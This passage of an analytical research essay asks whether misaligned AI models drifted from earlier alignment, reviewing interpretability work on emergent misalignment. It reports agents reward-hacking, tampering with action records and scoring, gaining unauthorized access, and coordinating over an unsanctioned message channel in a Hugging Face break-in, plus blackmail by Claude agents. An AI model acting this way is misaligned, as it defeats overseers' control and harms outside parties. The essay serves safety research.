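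The feature misses some cases, however. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even when those models scored as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, linked to incoherence. Low activation therefore can't rule out misbehaviour, let alone rule out that the model was once aligned.

Retraining the insecure-code model on good health advice lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%. The feature's activation also fell, but it stayed above its original level. An internal trace can therefore remain after most of the visible misbehaviour has gone. But this is a trace of harmful training rather than of alignment, and the researchers could recognise it only because they knew the original level.

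### Persona features in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same domain. They subtracted each feature's average activation in the second copy from its average in the first, which removes changes that come only from training on the domain itself.

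Between 7% and 27% of the features changed at all under either kind of fine-tuning. This range includes changes from harmless training, so it doesn't measure how much of a network is involved in misalignment. A small fraction of the features accounted for most of the total change. Even most of the features with the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases had no obvious connection with alignment. Among the rest, in all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, crisis support, empathy and the assistant's identity.

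The researchers selected 126 of these features for steering, and 25 of them produced coherent but misaligned answers. In Gemma 3, steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak characters produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect. But the size of a feature's change did not predict how well steering with it would work, so the before-and-after ranking can only suggest candidates.

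Steering the medical model to strengthen a Llama feature linked to claims of being an assistant also cut its misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. The drifted model therefore still had an internal representation that could produce better behavior. This representation could be left over from when the model was aligned, but a pretrained model may have a similar one from training on text about assistants. Vetter and colleagues steered only post-trained models and their fine-tuned copies, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

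To see what kind of text might have created the features, the researchers searched a million web documents for those that activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment. They used a public collection because they had no access to the models' pretraining data. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic blog posts.

Fine-tuning on such documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, even when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. Fine-tuning on artificial dialogues based on the same documents did, at a rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3. Dialogues based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% at the same training setting. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, rather than create a new one. This explanation does not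 depend on the assistant having behaved well beforehand.

### A shared direction that doesn't always transfer

Wang and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who computed a direction without an autoencoder by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the aligned model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models improved their behaviour. Li and colleagues report that the directions from different harmful datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

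Li and colleagues found that this similarity depends on the format of the training data. In OLMo, the similarity between the directions from medical and financial advice averaged 0.77, while the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

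Weight measurements also suggest that misalignment from different domains depends partly on the same weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and set them to zero before harmful fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow bad behaviour but became less broadly misaligned, often even when the weights had been identified in a different domain. All three domains (medicine, extreme sports and finance) involved advice, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose directions diverged mainly between advice and code.

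An investigator who finds no match with a known misalignment direction can't rule out drift, because harmful training in another format may have produced a different direction. A match would establish drift only if the same direction were rare in pretrained models given similar harmful training.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues correlated test prompts' closeness to the harmful training data with malice in the model's answers after fine-tuning on that data. They averaged the aligned starting model's activations over the training prompts, then measured each test prompt's distance from that average as 1 minus the cosine similarity. These distances can be calculated before any harmful fine-tuning, so they can be used to predict which prompts will later draw malicious answers.

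The average correlation of −0.73 may overstate how well this works for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and averaged the malice scores in each group, which smooths out individual differences. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appears in many layers. With the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where it had no such link to closeness.

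Their argument against a general switch to an evil persona depends on the same measure. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.75. When they told the starting models to be evil, it was only −0.08. But the −0.08 is an average of very different results, from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the instruction produced about the same dependence on distance as fine-tuning did. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't make a model equally evil everywhere, but the distance pattern can't reliably distinguish fine-tuning from a prompted persona.

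This measure does little to help identify a system's history, because computing it requires both the starting model and the harmful training data, which would already reveal that history.

### The Assistant Axis before and after post-training

Another approach is to locate the Assistant among the characters a model can play. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five instructions. The researchers averaged each character's activations, then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

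In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end of this direction, but much closer to the middle on the next nine. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average over the characters.

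Steering models towards the Assistant made them more resistant to role-play jailbreaks, while steering them away made them more willing to claim human names and careers. Some conversations also moved models away from the Assistant, especially those with emotionally vulnerable users. This "persona drift" happens without any change to the weights, so it differs from drift caused by later training. A low position on the axis can therefore come from the conversation rather than from harmful fine-tuning.

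The axis also seems to exist before post-training. The researchers gave the pretrained version of Gemma 2 the answers its post-trained version had written, and found nearly identical main directions in the two versions. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports that the axis looks very similar in the pretrained and post-trained models it compared. In pretrained models, the axis is already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

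The similarity in Gemma may arise partly because both versions processed the same text. Even so, finding the axis in an unknown model would not be evidence of earlier alignment, because a pretrained model can represent the difference between a consultant and a ghost without behaving like a consultant by default.

A model's usual position on the axis might be more informative, if drifted models stay nearer the Assistant end than equally harmful pretrained models do. Researchers would have to define the axis using a fixed set of assistant answers, as they did for pretrained Gemma. If they used the unknown model's own default answers instead, a malicious default character would define the "Assistant" end.

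### The need for an aligned checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. The comparison by Wang and colleagues shows how activations changed between an aligned checkpoint and a later one. A system that was never aligned has no aligned checkpoint, so comparing any checkpoints its developers saved could show only how activations changed between unaligned versions.

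If the investigator has an earlier checkpoint, the simplest way to find out whether it was aligned is to test its behavior. Internal features can then help explain what later training changed, but they aren't needed to establish the model's history. Costa and Vicente's finding that fewer directions separated characters also depended on comparison with a known starting model.

Suppose the toxic persona feature has an activation of 8, on an arbitrary scale, in a misbehaving model. Three different histories could produce this measurement. Post-training may have kept the activation at 2 until harmful fine-tuning raised it to 8. The same fine-tuning may have raised it from 5 to 8 in a pretrained model. Or the pretrained model may have been at 8 from the start because the test dialogue resembled a scene with a villain.

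The feature's origin can't distinguish the two cases either, because the autoencoder that revealed it learned its features from pretrained GPT-4o. If the persona theory is right, training on insecure code should also strengthen such a feature in a pretrained model. Betley and colleagues compared two suitable versions of Qwen but measured only behaviour. Measuring the feature in both versions, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether its final level depends on earlier alignment.

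Public checkpoints could sometimes fill the gap. If the unknown system is a modified copy of an open model, an investigator could compare its weights with the published pretrained and post-trained versions. Brief fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a much closer match with the post-trained version would be strong evidence that the system started from it. This method doesn't require interpreting the system's features, but it fails if the developer never released the earlier versions.

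### Testing for a goal inside a language model

The goal theory predicts representations of outcomes and plans rather than character traits. A feature that responds to the word "power" would not confirm the theory, because a model needs such a feature to summarise a history book. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes a model more malicious, but this doesn't show the model was using a plan to reach any particular outcome.

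Experiments on small agents came closer to the required test. Editing a channel that tracked the cheese could send the maze mouse to a chosen place, and editing a Sokoban agent's planned route could change the route it took. In a language model, researchers would have to identify a represented outcome, replace it with another, and check that the model used its skills to reach the new one. The effect should hold across several tasks and wordings, because a change of topic could otherwise look like a change of goal.

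Even a successful test would show only that a model has a goal now, not whether it was ever aligned, since once-aligned models can acquire goals too. A failed test would be weak evidence against a goal, because plans are much harder to find in a language model than in the Sokoban agents.

### Conclusions from the final weights alone

An investigator who has only the final weights can still run the system, record its activations and steer it. If weakening one feature sharply reduces misbehaviour and leaves other abilities intact, the investigator can conclude that the feature currently helps cause the misbehaviour. Training a new autoencoder may take a lot of compute, as Wang and colleagues used 136 billion tokens of text for theirs. Simpler methods that subtract activations, such as those that gave nearly perpendicular directions for harmful conduct and self-description, also need no earlier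 checkpoint. None of these measurements shows when a feature began to influence behaviour.

Orgad and colleagues offer a better candidate for a lasting trace of alignment. They bypassed a model's safeguards to collect harmful answers, then gave every weight a score:

score = weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of the weight's score, so a strongly negative score means the weight supports the answer. Orgad and colleagues set the most important of these weights to zero, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers while largely preserving general abilities.

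Aligned models showed this separation much more clearly than their pretrained versions. In the pretrained Llama model, the researchers could not reduce harmful answers without a comparable loss of factual recall. Checkpoints of OLMo 3 show the separation developing gradually. After supervised fine-tuning, it mostly reflected the model's ability to refuse and disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. Once developers had trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, some of the separation remained even with refusal disabled.

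An investigator could run this test on an unknown model without needing an earlier checkpoint. A clear separation would be evidence of earlier alignment training, though pretrained Qwen models also showed some separation. They refused some harmful requests too, perhaps because their pretraining data had already partly aligned them. Across models, separation correlated strongly with refusal, so the test may often reveal little more than counting refusals of harmful requests would.

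A lack of separation would be weaker evidence that the system was never aligned. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit alignment training, showed no separation once the researchers disabled its refusals. A helpful-only model might therefore look like a pretrained one. Harmful fine-tuning might also erase the separation in a model that had it.

The separation may survive insecure-code training, because harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to depend on different mechanisms. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests, and Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment. To check, researchers could fine-tune pretrained and aligned OLMo checkpoints on the same insecure code and repeat the weight test on both. If only the once-aligned model kept a clear separation,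 its final weights would provide evidence of its history that its misbehaviour alone did not.

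## Observations of agents in large-scale training and use

The experiments so far mostly used models with short, known training histories, such as an assistant fine-tuned on a few thousand harmful examples. Companies now also train models as agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. These agents have longer training histories, and outsiders know only part of them.

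### Mixed training histories

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes the model's training. Anthropic pretrained it on web text, other datasets and text written by other models, then post-trained it extensively to be an assistant that follows the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Post-training included reinforcement learning on tasks. Anthropic also made a helpful-only version during this process.

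An agent like this has features of both kinds of system being compared. Like the insecure-code version of GPT-4o, it learned characters from human text and was trained to behave well. Like the maze mouse, it also learned to act from rewards that may only have happened to match what its designers wanted. If it misbehaves in a persistent, goal-directed way, the task rewards could be the cause, even though the model was once aligned.

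It is also becoming less clear where alignment training falls in the order of training. OpenAI now adds alignment data during pretraining and is extending rewards for aligned behaviour across its reinforcement learning. If a model is trained to behave well and rewarded for cheating during the same weeks, no single checkpoint separates the aligned model from the one that later drifted.

Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) mentions the company's research on "natural emergent misalignment", which links reward hacking to broader misbehaviour. Anthropic produced misaligned models on purpose, but did not find that small changes to its production training readily led to coherent or subtle misalignment. The study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, so Anthropic has limited confidence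 that the finding applies to the much more capable Mythos Preview.

The name "Claude Sonnet 4" could refer to any model in the family, from a pretrained checkpoint to a finished assistant, so it doesn't show which side of the comparison the research informs. Broad misalignment after learning to cheat would be drift if the research started from a finished assistant, but not if it started from a pretrained checkpoint. A checkpoint taken partway through post-training would fall between the two.

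### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

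OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and use only the flaw named in its task. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

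Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from this group. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others.

Agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the secret string that counted as a solution. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a second check of their transcripts would fail any agent that had obtained the string improperly. METR says OpenAI ran no such check, so the string alone would have been enough.

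Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the check they had imagined. Some found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and about 700 eventually joined an attack that reached parts of the company's production systems.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents were already confident that their task was impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by a Redwood researcher, also lists finding solutions as a reason, but a less common one.

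### Signs of a goal or a persona

The agents' behaviour was much more goal-directed than the insecure-code model's answers. They tried to swap the program they had to attack for an easier one, tamper with records of their actions, and interfere with the scoring. All three were ways to get a passing score. The theory of learned goals predicts this pattern, which also resembles goal misgeneralisation because a passing score and an honest solution normally occur together.

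The agents' exact goal is harder to identify. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this, unless it thought it had already failed. Many of the agents recruited for these experiments did think they had failed, or had little of their budget left. But METR also describes the agents as generally inclined to help other agents, which training in collaboration might explain.

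Anthropic reports a milder version of this pattern in the training of Mythos Preview. When blocked, the model sometimes gave itself more access to the system it was working in. Anthropic observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but saw no clear cases of deceptive or highly surprising actions unrelated to solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

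The motives that METR and Greenblatt describe don't suggest a hostile character. The reasons Greenblatt lists for joining the attack concern the scorer, task solutions and access to shared resources. By contrast, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst cases his team found was a malicious code change submitted with a misleading description.

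The agents also wrote openly about tricking the scorer. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found that they didn't seem interested in falsifying their written thoughts. This fits poorly with deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its goal from the people training it.

The agents' apparent lack of malice is weaker evidence against a persona. Pretraining text depicts many hackers who enjoy the contest and wish nobody harm, so the persona selection model could also explain these agents. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The model's summaries may therefore make the agents' motives look better than they were.

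Behaviour varied between agents. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a case from the report in which an agent called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another agent found the Hugging Face credentials and helped start the attack, but vetoed a plan to manipulate people into giving access.

The amount of variation depends on which agents we count. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. If we treat these agents as repeated attempts at one task, their error-incoherence would be at most 0.1. If we instead count all the agents launched, the 700 attackers were no more than about 7% of the total, which would raise the upper limit to at least 0.93. Neither figure is a proper measurement, because repeated sampling assumes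 independent attempts at the same task. These agents had different tasks and read each other's messages, so they may have acted alike because they persuaded each other.

OpenAI also found that agents joined the message board more often when they could reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent with longer reasoning. The two findings don't conflict, because OpenAI measured only how often this misconduct occurred, not how incoherent the agents' errors were.

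In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they used the system prompt and software of its products. The product prompts encourage models to stay within bounds, so the drop may only mean that the models follow instructions. A helpful-only model might respond the same way.

### No control model

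The incident has no control model. To find out whether earlier alignment made a difference, researchers would have to run the same test on the internal model after pretraining, after alignment training and after reinforcement learning on tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol is only a rough comparison, because its 5% share of the attackers doesn't show how likely its agents were to join unless we know how many of the launched agents ran on it.

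METR couldn't query the internal model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers, so it couldn't give the model the questionnaires used on other drifted models. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also complained that METR apparently couldn't run ablation experiments, which remove one factor at a time to see whether the behaviour changes.

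The choice of which incidents to investigate also biases the evidence. Investigators studied this break-in in detail because it was serious, and an incompetent or erratic agent is unlikely to break into a company's servers. A collection of serious incidents will therefore contain many skilful, persistent agents even if most misbehaviour is incoherent. The break-in shows that agents with mixed histories can misbehave in a goal-directed way, but not how often they do.

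The internal model's training history is also only partly public. METR understands that it was neither a helpful-only model nor one built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but OpenAI redacted some of the context about its training. The model probably had some training to avoid harm, but it is unclear how much, or whether this came before or after it learned to cheat. OpenAI also left how the behaviour arose in training out of METR's investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this question.

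### How developers explain misalignment

OpenAI's own report includes part of the missing history. The company reviewed past training runs that had contributed to the internal model and found that cheating increased as training went on. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased during one of these runs, and some were rewarded.

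The July attack escalated conduct that had already appeared in training. During training runs in May, agents whose tasks depended on missing files had left each other notes in the same shared service, and one had used another person's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. In the insecure-code experiment, by contrast, the misbehaviour spread to subjects unrelated to the training data.

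In April 2026, Anthropic listed five ways a developer might accidentally produce a misaligned model. It expects the first two to leave signs in the post-training data or task design, while the other three may leave none. The table's last column is an inference from Anthropic's descriptions.

| Source | What happens | Does it count as drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misalignment | Training encourages the bad behaviour itself | Yes, if the model was aligned beforehand |
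| Emergent misalignment | Training encourages one kind of misbehaviour, and others follow | Yes, if the model was aligned beforehand |
| Pretraining misalignment | Bad behaviour from pretraining survives post-training | No, because the behaviour is older than the alignment training |
| Proxy misalignment | Examples that look harmless one by one teach a bad lesson together | Only if they came after alignment training |
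| Deceptive alignment | The model hides misaligned reasoning behind good conduct | Unclear, because its earlier alignment may have been an act |

The break-in probably had more than one of these sources. The rewarded cheating is direct misalignment. The message board may have started as proxy misalignment, because OpenAI believes agents first learned to cooperate through an official collaboration tool and then extended this to unapproved channels. Training later rewarded the unofficial cooperation too, which made it direct misalignment.

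Anthropic expects misalignment from pretraining or proxies to depend on context and lack a coherent strategy, so it considers these sources less severe at current capability levels. The message board suggests that they may not stay less severe. A habit there began as a harmless-looking generalisation, and after further rewards, hundreds of agents used it to coordinate an attack.

Anthropic believes that misalignment from pretraining is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models acting as agents. If so, the models were previously aligned in most areas, but post-training never fully removed this behaviour. An auditor who knew that Claude had been through alignment training might mistake the blackmail for drift and try to restore a good disposition that never existed. The same could be true of the internal model if its alignment training covered ordinary conversations but not what to do when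 a task is impossible. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the model was ever aligned in the kind of situation where it misbehaved, as well as whether it was ever aligned at all.
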